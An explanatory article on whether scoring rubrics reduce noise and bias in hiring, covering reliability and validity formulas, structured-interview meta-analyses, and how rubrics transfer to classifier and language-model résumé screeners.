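# Scoring rubrics as a safeguard in hiring, and whether they work for machine-learning screening tools

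## What is a scoring rubric, and what is it meant to prevent?

A scoring rubric is a written guide for rating people or their work. It lists the criteria reviewers must use, describes what each score level looks like, and explains how to combine the scores. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and civil services, universities and research funders use them to choose among applicants. In hiring, a rubric is meant to keep an application's result from depending on who reads it, and to keep the reader focused on things that matter for the job.

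A program is now often the first to read a job application. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 90% for the share of US employers that use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Some of these programs learn from an employer's past choices. Others are general-purpose language models, which follow written instructions and so can be given a rubric much as a new panel member would be. Whether the rubric still works as a safeguard in these programs depends on what it was meant to prevent on a human panel.

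### The parts of a rubric

Bristol Community College's *Rubric Design Guide*, a handout for teachers, uses the education scholar Popham's three features of a rubric: criteria, definitions of quality, and a scoring strategy. Hiring rubrics have the same features, but it helps to divide them a little further.

The criteria come from the job. In its guide *Structured Interviews* (2008), the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tells federal agencies to begin with a job analysis, a study of the job's tasks and the abilities a new employee needs from the start. An interview typically covers four to six of those abilities, each rated on a scale with at least three levels and preferably five to seven.

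A numerical scale alone doesn't make scores consistent, because one reviewer may give a 4 to an answer that another would give a 3. The University of South Carolina's *Rating Guide* notes that panel members too often differ on what a "good" answer is. Rubrics therefore use anchors, which are descriptions or sample answers that show what a given score level looks like. OPM has experienced staff write anchors separately, discuss them, and keep the ones they agree on. In one OPM example, an investigator is looking into money laundering at a car dealership, and a suspect offers the investigator a car at well below market value. Accepting the offer is unsatisfactory, declining and documenting it is satisfactory, and a superior candidate would also probe how the dealership can afford such a price. OPM adds that interviewers should treat anchors for questions about past behavior as a general guide,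 since real answers will vary with people's experience.

Weights determine how much each criterion counts. On a question-and-answer page, also titled *Structured Interviews*, OPM recommends equal weights and asks agencies that use unequal weights to document why.

The last part of a rubric is the rule for combining scores, which varies considerably between institutions. Under Louisiana State Civil Service's *Interview Guide* (2026), each panelist calculates a candidate's points as a percentage of the maximum, and the panel averages those percentages. A candidate who scores 60% or more is considered qualified, though a lower score does not automatically rule anyone out. Adding up separate scores by a fixed rule like this is called mechanical combination. By contrast, *Scoring System and Procedure*, an archived guide from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US funder of medical research,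 tells reviewers that the overall score should reflect their whole evaluation of a proposal and should not be an average of the criterion scores. Both documents are rubrics in the ordinary sense, but the NIH guide brings reviewers' general impressions back in at the final step.

Here is a rubric, invented for illustration, for hiring a caseworker in a public benefits office. Applicants answer one written question per criterion. In the first question, adapted from OPM's guide, a very angry client says that a check the office sent five days ago never arrived and that no one will help her. Applicants describe what they would do.

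| Criterion | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing with distressed clients | Argues, or tells her to wait | Stays polite and sends her to the payments team | Stays polite, traces the payment, and tells her what will happen and when |
| Applying rules to a case | Cites no rule, or the wrong one | Finds the right rule for a routine case | Finds the right rule where two seem to conflict, and explains the choice |
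| Keeping case records | Describes no records | Describes notes that a colleague could follow | Describes notes from which an appeals officer could check the decision |

Reviewers give 1 or 3 to answers that fall between two anchors. The criteria carry equal weight, so totals run from 0 to 12, and everyone with 8 or more gets an interview.

### Why large institutions like them

Rubrics fit best in what might be called high-bureaucracy review, where many reviewers work under written rules, record their reasons, and may have to defend the outcome on appeal. The British civil service has all these features. A 2010 statute requires appointment on merit after fair and open competition, and departments must follow the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles*, which interpret that requirement. The Commission's *Ten top tips* explains that auditors trace candidates from application to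 outcome, so departments need clear records of who succeeded, failed or withdrew. Under the government's *Complaints procedure*, candidates complain first to the hiring department and then to the Commission.

Universities use rubrics more loosely in appointments. The sample form in the University of Maryland's *Constructing Clear Candidate Evaluation Criteria and Using Rubrics in Candidate Evaluation* rates an invented candidate from 1 to 5 on five criteria, with a comment beside each score. She gets a 3 for attracting outside funding because she has won only small grants, and 20 out of 25 overall. The university tells committees to use such totals as a basis for discussion and not as the only way to decide who advances. For grant panels, NIH's *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025) sets a scale from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) and tells reviewers to explain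 the basis for their score. NIH reviewers currently score two broad factors and judge a third only for sufficiency.

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the classic account of why such offices run on written rules. His essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, describes officials who keep files, apply general rules that they can learn, and answer to a higher office to which the public can appeal. Weber contrasted this with government by privilege and personal favor, and wrote that officials conduct business by "calculable rules" and "without regard for persons". A rubric suits such an office well. The office can fix it before anyone knows who will apply, keep the completed forms on file, and give an appeals officer something to check the decision against. Weber's bureaucracy was an ideal type. Sager and Rosser (2021) stress in *Weberian Bureaucracy*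 that he meant it as a yardstick for studying real offices, not a description of them or advice on how to run one. Weber also conceded in an aside that bureaucracy can obstruct the handling of cases on their individual merits.

### Two reviewers, one application

Suppose a full and careful review would give an application for a caseworker job 7 points out of 12. Reviewer A gives it 9 and Reviewer B gives it 5. The cut-off for an interview is 8, so whether the applicant gets one depends on which reviewer scores the application.

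That is noise, or unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. It can also arise within one person, if B would have given the same file a 7 on a different morning. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) collects examples from medicine, law and public health, including judges who pass different sentences on people who committed the same crime. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that the word "unwanted" matters because variation is sometimes harmless or even desirable. A panel may well want one member who knows benefits law and another who knows clients, but it does not want them to score the same answer four points apart against the same anchor.

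Noise is also hard to notice. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman says that people can recognize bias in a single decision, such as the rejection of a woman because she is a woman, while noise shows up only in a set of judgements. An office that sends each file to one reader will never see that A and B disagree unless it has both score the same files separately. British guidance on *Application of Success Profiles during HR Director recruitment* requires panel members to score each question independently before they agree on an overall score.

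In the example, A was two points too high and B two points too low, so their average is exactly right. If both reviewers instead give the file a 10 because they admire elegant prose and this applicant writes beautifully, the average is three points too high, and adding ten more reviewers with the same taste would not correct it. This is systematic error, which points the same way on average and does not cancel when the panel averages its scores. Kahneman calls it "bias", but in discussions of hiring that word usually means something narrower.

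Group bias is a narrower problem, a systematic error that favors or penalizes applicants of a particular group. Suppose both reviewers, without quite realizing it, take off two points when an applicant's name looks foreign. Our 7-point application, sent in under such a name, gets a 5 from both A and B. A preference for elegant prose can have a similar effect, even if reviewers give no thought to anyone's origin, when people writing in a second language lose points on a criterion that has nothing to do with style.

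Reliability and validity describe a whole set of scores. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same candidates agree, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between candidates rather than between readers or days. Validity is how well scores measure what they are meant to measure. In hiring, researchers often express it as the correlation between selection scores and later job performance.

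Noise hurts both, since a score that depends on who read the file cannot track the applicant's ability very well. But scores can be reliable and still fail to track ability, as the last two stories show. If A and B share a taste for fine prose and a reaction to foreign names, they can agree on every one of a hundred applications, which is perfect reliability, and still send the wrong people to interview. An office that checked only whether its reviewers agreed would miss the problem. Anchors may not help either, because a panel that wrote "expresses ideas elegantly" into the top level of each criterion would build the shared mistake into the rubric.

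### Two kinds of machine screener

A trained classifier is a model that learns from past labelled cases to predict a label such as "interview" or "reject". Bommasani and colleagues studied one such system, from a vendor called pymetrics. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the game records of at least 50 current employees in the role, as examples of suitable people, and on random profiles from its database, as examples of everyone else. The model then gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. The output is "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it. A "do not recommend" usually means that no hiring manager will consider the applicant further.

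Nobody writes down criteria for such a system to apply. The employer influences it mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples, and the model learns what sets them apart. A classifier can also learn from résumés. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built one for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm and trained it to predict whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. This is a prediction about the firm's own later decisions as well as about the applicant, and it can differ from a prediction of how well the applicant would do the job.

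A language-model screener is a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, that an employer prompts to score, sort or compare applications. The employer need not supply any past decisions. The model receives instructions, the application and usually a job description, and it returns text in a form that varies. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) gave a model a job description and a summary of the applicant, and asked for whole-number scores from 1 to 10 for competence, agency and fit. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave the model two résumés at a time and had it answer "first" or "second", in one version with a sentence or two of justification. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) put evaluation criteria and a few sample résumés in the prompt, and the model returned a quality score.

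The last of these closely resembles a human reviewer's packet, with the sample résumés in place of anchors. The prompt in *Bias in the Tails* has criteria and a scale but hardly any anchors. It defines 1 as the worst possible evaluation and 10 as the best possible, but doesn't define the scores in between, so the model has to interpret a 6 for itself. The caseworker rubric could therefore go into a language model's prompt word for word, but a classifier like the one from pymetrics has no obvious place for it.

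### Three questions about transfer

Asking whether the safeguard "works" for machines runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether scoring is consistent, meaning that the same application gets the same score on a second run and when only its layout or wording changes. The pymetrics models meet the first condition, because identical game records always produce identical scores. This let Bommasani and colleagues compute how each applicant would have fared with every model the vendor had.

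Another question is about validity, whether people with high scores go on to do better work. Consistent scores don't establish this. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) includes two simple word-matching programs that reversed only 4.0% and 5.2% of their comparisons between résumés when the presentation changed. The paper warns against taking this as a sign that they are good screeners, because the test deliberately left many of the rubric's phrases in place for the programs to match. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games predict performance.

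To judge whether a screener treats groups of applicants alike, US regulators look for adverse impact, a gap in selection rates that is statistically significant and leaves one group below four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group. When all applications were pooled, pymetrics' selection rate for every racial group was above that four-fifths threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at positions separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions they could test. A screener can therefore score every applicant by the same fixed procedure and still reject one group at a much higher rate. Such a gap does not by itself prove that the screener makes systematic errors about one group, since that would require knowing how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

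## How does a rubric reduce disagreement between reviewers?

A rubric specifies what a 4 means, which abilities matter most, and how to combine several impressions into one number. Without a rubric, reviewers decide these things for themselves, and two careful people can differ on any of them. Different parts of a rubric address different kinds of disagreement.

### The error equation

To measure the total error in a set of scores, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein take the gap between each score and the correct one, square it, and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the book to cancer radiotherapy and restate its central equation. With "systematic error" in place of the book's "bias", it is:

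Mean squared error = (systematic error)² + (noise)²

Systematic error here is the average of the errors, and noise is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from that average. The equation holds because each error is the average error plus a remainder. Squaring each error produces a cross term, and the cross terms cancel in the average because the remainders sum to zero.

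In the caseworker example, Reviewer A's 9 and Reviewer B's 5 missed the correct score of 7 by +2 and −2. The mean squared error is 4, all of it from noise. Suppose both reviewers also take off two points for a foreign name, so the scores become 7 and 3. The average error is then −2 and the standard deviation of the errors is still 2, so the mean squared error is (−2)² + 2² = 8. Reviewer A's score is now correct only because A's generosity happens to cancel A's prejudice.

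Kahneman told Behavioral Scientist that systematic error and noise are equivalent in the mathematics of accuracy. A given cut in squared noise reduces total squared error by the same amount, however large the systematic error is. Noise is also easier to measure, because the gap between scores of 9 and 5 is visible even to someone who doesn't know the right score was 7, while finding systematic error requires some idea of the right score.

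### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Suppose A and B also score another application, and both give it an 8.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Application 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reviewer's average | 8.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

On average, A gives two points more than B. This is level noise, the difference between harsh and lenient reviewers. If that were their only difference, A would score both applications two points higher than B, but the actual gaps are four points and zero. The remaining disagreement is pattern noise, which comes from reviewers responding differently to particular cases. Perhaps the first applicant is good with clients but vague about rules, and B cares most about rules.

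The square of the total noise is the sum of the squares of level noise and pattern noise. Each reviewer's average is one point from the joint average, so the level variance is 1. After adjusting for that difference, each score is still one point from the application's average, so the pattern variance is also 1. The total is 2, which equals the average of the variances on Application 1 (4) and Application 2 (0).

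Occasion noise is variation in a single reviewer's judgments, and the book treats it as part of pattern noise. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Fatigue and time pressure are typical causes. A bad day may explain some of B's apparent strictness about rules.

Level noise does little harm when every reviewer scores every applicant and the office interviews the top ten, because A's generosity raises every applicant's score equally. It does a great deal of harm when the office divides the files between reviewers. Pattern noise changes the ranking, so it does harm in both cases.

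Reviewers can disagree more because they weigh qualities differently than because some are more severe than others. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analyzed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to published biomedical papers on a platform called H1 Connect. The experts rated papers as good, very good or exceptional, and could add tags such as "new finding" or "good for teaching". In a simple model, differences in severity between experts accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings, and differences between papers for 18%. When the model also allowed each expert to attach personal weights to the qualities behind the tags, severity accounted for 11.5% of the variation, personal weights for 49.5%, and papers and their journals together for 7%. The share for personal weights fell to 0.6% when the researchers shuffled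 the tags at random, which suggests that the model's flexibility alone did not produce the larger figure.

The exact split deserves some caution. Most papers had only one rating, although the results were similar for papers with at least two, except that severity accounted for a smaller share. The experts chose the tags themselves, so the tags partly reflect their opinions. They also chose which papers to rate, and papers that experts think worth recommending will not vary much in quality. Ward and colleagues also did not test a rubric. But if pattern noise is anywhere near this large in hiring, persuading harsh reviewers to be kinder would leave most of the disagreement.

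### What each part of a rubric acts on

| Part of the rubric or procedure | Noise it mainly acts on | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Level | A trial of training that explains the scale |
| Fixed criteria and weights | Pattern | Arithmetic, once reviewers agree on each criterion |
| Separate scoring of each criterion | Pattern and occasion | Reasoning about first impressions |
| Independent scoring before discussion | None directly, but it lets errors cancel in the average | Experiments on how reviewers influence each other |
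| Reviewer training | Level and pattern | Trials with mixed results |

Anchors reduce level noise when reviewers misread the scale. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) point out in *Grant Peer Review* that professors are used to a grading scale on which 50% is a fail, while the middle of NIH's nine-point scale means a good proposal. A professor who wants to fail a proposal may therefore give it a score that NIH takes as praise. The researchers randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about the scale, then asked them to match four of NIH's own descriptions, such as "strong but has numerous minor weaknesses", to scores. Those who watched the video got 74% of the answers right, compared with 35% for those who didn't, and reliability was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it. Experienced reviewers, who had served on an average of 19 panels,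 did no better than novices.

But nobody in that trial scored an actual proposal, and the professors could not look at the descriptions while they answered. The trial shows that reviewers often don't know the scale, a problem that keeping the descriptions in front of them might largely solve. It does not show that reviewers who know the scale will agree on a real proposal's score. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of specialist search-dog handlers, found that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some raters.

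Fixed criteria and weights reduce pattern noise, partly because reviewers no longer choose their own weights. Suppose reviewers A and B agree that an applicant deserves a 4 for dealing with clients, a 3 for applying rules and a 1 for keeping records. With equal weights the total is 8 out of 12, just enough for an interview. If A privately gives half the weight to clients and splits the rest equally, A's total is 9. If B does the same with records, B's total is 6.75 and the applicant doesn't get an interview. A fixed rule for adding the scores removes this disagreement completely. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), in which evaluators rated the quality of peer reviews, estimates how differently people turn criterion scores into an overall score separately from how harsh or lenient they are.

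Fixed weights can still be wrong. If record-keeping is what matters most in casework, a panel with equal weights will make the same mistake about this applicant every time, so what was noise becomes systematic error. Some personal weighting also reflects knowledge. *The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, a set of guidelines for medical teachers, mentions the assessor who is an expert in patient-centered interviewing and watches only for that skill. A common rubric loses some of what such a person notices unless the panel writes it into the criteria.

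Weights help only if reviewers judge each criterion separately. Reviewers tend to form a general impression and let it color every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. A reviewer charmed by an applicant's first answer may then give three 4s, while a colleague who disliked the opening sentence gives three 2s. These impressions vary between reviewers, and from day to day for the same reviewer, so they should add both pattern and occasion noise. Scoring each criterion on its own evidence, before thinking about the total, is meant to limit this effect. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony draw on research about hiring to propose the same method for company decisions such as acquisitions, but they do not test it in an experiment. In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman described its purpose as "to delay intuition".

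Independent scoring is meant to stop one reviewer's error from spreading to the others. It does not make reviewers agree, and it may well expose how far apart they are. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* describes an experiment in which 277 academics from seven US medical schools scored funding applications and then saw scores that supposedly came from other experts. The researchers had randomly chosen whether these scores would be higher or lower than the academic's own. Of the academics, 47.1% changed their score, while nobody did in a control group that could revise its scores but saw no others.

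Discussion can bring a panel's reviewers into agreement without making an applicant's score depend less on which panel reviews the application. Pier et al. (2017) convened four mock NIH panels with 42 reviewers and gave them overlapping sets of 25 applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Within panels, agreement between the assigned reviewers rose from an average of 0.09 before discussion to 0.55 afterwards. Between panels, agreement about the same applications fell from 0.23 to 0.10. For one application, the assigned reviewers' scores before discussion averaged the equivalent of 20 on one panel and 33 on another, on a scale where 10 is best and 90 is worst. After discussion, the two panels' final scores were 20 and 50.

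Only twelve applications were discussed in more than one panel, so the widening between panels could partly be chance. Pier et al. also had no correct scores to check either set against. Discussion may also bring out a fact that one reviewer missed. Still, an office that looked only at scores after the meeting would think its reviewers agreed well, even though an applicant's result depended heavily on the panel. Wahid and colleagues suggest that doctors record their recommendations before they discuss a case, but concede that this takes time.

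### What training adds

Training lets reviewers practice with the rubric and find out where they go wrong. In frame-of-reference training, the best-studied version, reviewers go through the criteria and anchors, score a practice case, compare their scores, and hear why the case deserves a particular rating. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, pooled the available studies and found that this training makes ratings more accurate.

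*Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) examined where the improvement comes from by combining four studies, in which 471 students received either this training or a general session of the same length, about 45 minutes. Both groups used the same rating form and heard the same definitions of the criteria. The students then rated two videos of managers meeting a subordinate, one performing below average and one above. Level noise was close to zero in both groups. The students differed instead in how far apart they placed the weak manager and the strong one, a form of pattern noise. Its variance was 0.273 in the group given the general session and 0.149 in the trained group. Nearly all the benefit came from ratings of the weak manager, whom untrained students rated more generously. This suggests the training would help more with screening out unsuitable applicants than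 with choosing among strong finalists, although two videos are a narrow basis for either conclusion.

Other trials have been less encouraging. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training showed trends toward improvement but had no significant effect on reliability or validity. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, tested a cheaper method with 42 reviewers at a Norwegian foundation. Half received reports comparing their own scores with the whole committee's, and the rest received only general information about the last round. Across 2,398 pairs of reviews, the individual reports did not bring reviewers' scores closer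 together.

One possible reason is that such a report shows reviewers that they are lenient, but not which proposals they have misjudged or what a 6 should look like. The foundation's overall scale ran from one to ten, with the instruction that "ten is the best". Feedback on severity addresses level noise and can do little about other sources of disagreement.

### Reliability and the number of reviewers

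The effect of all these measures shows up in reliability:

Reliability = candidate variance ÷ (candidate variance + error variance)

Scores vary partly because candidates differ (candidate variance) and partly because of noise (error variance). Reliability is candidate variance divided by the sum of the two. If both variances are 1.0, reliability is 1.0 ÷ 2.0 = 0.50. A rubric that halves the error variance raises reliability to 1.0 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67.

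Averaging two independent reviewers has exactly the same effect, because their separate errors partly cancel and the error variance of the average is half that of one reviewer. With *k* reviewers, the error variance falls to one *k*th. Putting that into the formula gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

Reliability of the average of *k* reviewers = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

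Here *r* is the reliability of a single reviewer. If *r* is 0.50, two reviewers together have a reliability of 0.67, three have 0.75 and four have 0.80, but it takes nine to reach 0.90. If a rubric halves each reviewer's error variance, two reviewers reach 0.80, the same as four without a rubric. The formula assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, so it matters that they score before they talk.

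Reliability also depends on how much the candidates differ. If the same reviewers, with the same error variance of 1.0, score a shortlist with a candidate variance of only 0.5, reliability drops to 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33. Low agreement on finalists may therefore mean only that the finalists are similar.

### The ceiling on validity

Noise limits how well scores can predict job performance. Think of each score as a stable part, which the average of many independent ratings would approach, plus random error. Random error has no connection with how well someone later does the job, so it adds nothing to the relationship between scores and performance. It does spread the scores out, and this weakens the correlation by a factor equal to the square root of reliability:

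Validity = (correlation of the stable part with performance) × √reliability

No correlation can be greater than 1, so validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. The maximum validity is 0.71 when reliability is 0.50, and 0.82 when it is 0.67. Supervisors' ratings of performance are also noisy, which further lowers the correlation an employer can observe.

Higher reliability raises the ceiling on validity, but validity itself rises only if the stable part of the score is related to job performance. If that part correlates at 0.40 with performance, raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.67 raises validity from 0.28 to 0.33. If it is unrelated to performance, validity stays at zero. An office could measure applicants' height with a reliability close to 1 and learn nothing about who will make a good caseworker. A taste for elegant prose that two reviewers share also counts as part of the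 stable score, because an agreement statistic cannot separate it from a real difference between applicants.

### How narrow criteria can backfire

The formula also shows how a rubric can improve agreement and make selection worse. Reviewers may well disagree about whether an applicant's notes would let an appeals officer check a decision, but they will hardly ever disagree about whether the applicant mentions a date, a file number and a signature. If the broad criterion has a reliability of 0.50 and its stable part correlates at 0.60 with performance, its validity is 0.42. If a checklist of those three items has a reliability of 0.90 but its stable part correlates at only 0.30 with performance, its validity is 0.28.

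Narrow rubric items do not always make reviewers agree. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared a task checklist with a nine-item competency scale and a global rating of performance, using 144 assessments. The checklist had poor agreement between assessors and correlated at only 0.19 with the global rating, while the competency scale correlated with it at 0.85. Some of that 0.85 may be a halo effect, in which an assessor's general impression shapes both scores. But both broader scales also correlated significantly with a separate knowledge test, and the checklist did not. The checklist's poor agreement is not typical, since assessors in other medical simulations have agreed about as well on checklists as on global ratings.

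## How strong is the evidence that rubrics make ratings consistent and predictive?

Most of the evidence on rubrics in hiring comes from decades of research by psychologists comparing structured and unstructured job interviews. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a set scale, often with anchors. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an impression. The rubric is therefore only part of the difference, and it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the rubric and how much from asking everyone the same questions.

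### Agreement between interviewers

Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) pooled 111 measurements of agreement between interviewers in a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. For interviews with one interviewer at a time, Judge, Higgins and Cable (2000) give the average reliability as 0.59 for highly structured interviews and 0.37 for unstructured ones. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging two unstructured interviews would give a reliability of 0.54, and averaging three would give 0.64, so one highly structured interview is about as reliable as two or three unstructured ones. The structured and unstructured figures come from different studies, though, and employers that structure their interviews may also train their interviewers more carefully.

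Conway and colleagues looked separately at standard questions, standard evaluation of answers, and standard ways of combining ratings, and found that all three were related to reliability. Standard questions made more difference when interviewers met the applicant separately than when they sat on one panel, which makes sense because panel members hear the same answers whatever the questions are. Giving each applicant several ratings helped when interviewers combined the ratings mechanically, but there was no evidence that it helped when they combined them by judgment. That is a reason to doubt procedures, like the one in NIH's archived guide, in which interviewers score each criterion and then give an overall impression.

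*Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) pooled 125 coefficients covering 32,428 people and found an average reliability of 0.74 for panels and 0.44 for separate interviews by different interviewers. This gap reflects the difference between sharing an interview and holding separate ones, not the effect of a rubric. Panel members watch the same applicant give the same answers on the same day, so their agreement leaves out everything that would have been different in another interview.

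A footnote in *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) gives a rough idea of how much inconsistency a scoring rubric can reduce. Reliability averaged 0.81 when interviewers rated the same interview and 0.52 when two interviewers met the applicant on separate occasions. This implies that 19% of the variation in scores came from interviewers disagreeing about the same interview. Another 29% came from changes between interviews, which McDaniel and colleagues attribute to applicants answering differently, though some of it probably also came from interviewers asking different questions. A rubric acts mainly on the 19%. Standard questions can reduce part of the 29%, but neither can do much about changes in the applicant, such as the effects of poor sleep.

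For a long time, researchers mostly measured the easier kind of agreement, between people rating the same interview. When McDaniel and colleagues first searched for studies in which two people had interviewed the same applicants separately, they found only one coefficient, based on 37 applicants. OPM describes panel discussion of scores as usual, and employers can make a similar mistake if they measure agreement only after that discussion.

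Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch also report that highly structured interviews were less reliable than they had expected when different interviewers conducted them separately. Structure ought to help most in that situation, so the 0.59 from the earlier meta-analysis may be somewhat too high.

### Prediction of job performance

McDaniel and colleagues also pooled 245 validity coefficients covering 86,311 people. In the studies that measured job performance, its correlation with interview scores was 0.24 for structured interviews and 0.18 for unstructured ones. These raw figures understate how well interviews predict performance among applicants.

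Noise in supervisors' performance ratings lowers the measured validity of interviews. Correcting for it raised validity to 0.31 for structured interviews and 0.23 for unstructured ones. Range restriction also lowers measured validity. If the benefits office hires only applicants who scored at least 8 out of 12, it never observes the work of anyone who scored lower. The correlation between scores and performance is weaker within this narrow band than it would be among all applicants. Researchers correct for this by estimating how much more widely scores vary among applicants than among the people hired. With both corrections, validity was 0.44 for structured interviews and 0.33 for unstructured ones.

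The gap between structured and unstructured interviews may be larger in practice. These studies needed interviewers to record ratings, so even their "unstructured" interviews were probably more disciplined than an ordinary chat with a manager. But structure made almost no difference to how well interviews predicted success in training, with validities of 0.34 and 0.36.

Panels did not predict performance better than single interviewers, even though panel members agree closely. Among structured interviews, validity was 0.38 for panels and 0.46 for single interviewers. Averaging several people's scores should not make prediction worse, so the difference probably reflects the kinds of jobs and employers that used panels. Still, these results do not support the idea that high agreement within a panel means good prediction.

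The best-known validity figures are higher, at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published them in a 1998 summary, using only the studies in the McDaniel data in which supervisors rated performance specifically for research. That left 36 of the 106 coefficients for structured interviews and 9 of the 39 for unstructured ones. The recruiting software company Pin still quotes both figures in its guide *Structured Interviews* (2026).

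Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that these and many similar estimates were too high because researchers had misapplied the correction for range restriction. McDaniel and colleagues had applied the same correction to every study. They based it on 14 estimates, in which the scores of people hired varied on average 68% as much as applicants' scores. Such estimates generally come from predictive studies, which score applicants and follow up the ones who are hired. In a concurrent study, researchers instead interview current employees. The employer didn't use that interview to hire them, so their scores usually cover nearly the full range and need little correction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate in a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, that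 about 80% of studies across the meta-analyses they examined were concurrent.

McDaniel and colleagues had not reported which of their studies were predictive, so Sackett and colleagues dropped the range correction for that data. This gave validity estimates of 0.37 for structured interviews and 0.27 for unstructured ones. They then reanalyzed a newer, 2014 meta-analysis by Huffcutt and others, correcting only its predictive studies, and got 0.45 and 0.18. Weighting the two sets by sample size produced final estimates of 0.42 and 0.19.

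| Estimate | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| McDaniel and colleagues, both corrections | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Schmidt and Hunter, both corrections, research ratings only | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Sackett and colleagues, main estimate | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Sackett and colleagues, highest of their alternative corrections | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The revision lowered the estimate for structured interviews by about a fifth and the estimate for unstructured ones by half, so the advantage of structured interviews grew. Much of that growth comes from the newer data, in which unstructured interviews did particularly badly.

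The low estimate for unstructured interviews also fits the reliability evidence better. Conway and colleagues estimated that noise limits validity to 0.67 for highly structured interviews and 0.34 for unstructured ones. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.38 for unstructured interviews is above that limit. McDaniel's 0.33 is so close to the limit that the stable part of an interviewer's impression would have to predict performance almost perfectly, which is hard to believe.

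Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, dispute the revision because Sackett and colleagues corrected some selection methods for range restriction and not others, and then ranked them against each other. A difference between two methods might therefore come from the correction. They also object to ranking interviews alongside tests of cognitive ability, since an interview is a way of collecting information and can measure many abilities. They think researchers should correct all methods in the same way and report how the results change under other assumptions. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these complaints have nothing to do with conservative estimation, their rule of leaving out a correction when there is no sound basis for its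 size.

The objection is serious for the claim that structured interviews are the best selection method. It matters less for the comparison between structured and unstructured interviews, because Sackett and colleagues treated both the same way within each dataset. Under all the corrections they tried, the estimates stayed between 0.42 and 0.48 for structured interviews and between 0.19 and 0.22 for unstructured ones.

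A validity of 0.42 is useful but still allows many mistakes. If interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, about 64% of the applicants who score in the top half would also perform in the top half. That share would be 56% with a validity of 0.19 and 50% with a validity of zero.

### Why the average can mislead

The validity of structured interviews also varies widely across settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 0.19 around the average of 0.42, which puts the middle 80% of settings between about 0.18 and 0.66. Roughly one structured interview in ten would therefore predict performance no better than the average unstructured one. An employer can't assume that its own rubric has the average validity found in the literature.

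Huffcutt and Murphy (2023), in *Structured interviews: moving beyond mean validity*, suggest several reasons for the variation. Some interviewers rate each answer as they hear it, while others wait until the end. Some use anchors written for the question, while others use a generic scale. The wording of a question can also change what it measures. For example, "Tell me about an angry client" may lead applicants to describe either their typical behavior or their best, and the two are only weakly related.

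They also point to speaking ability. An excellent tax accountant who seems distant in an interview may lose to a livelier candidate who knows less about tax. If the livelier candidate charms every interviewer, the interviewers all make the same error, as with the taste for elegant prose in the caseworker example. Huffcutt and Murphy note that applicants often succeed in managing the impression they make, even in structured interviews.

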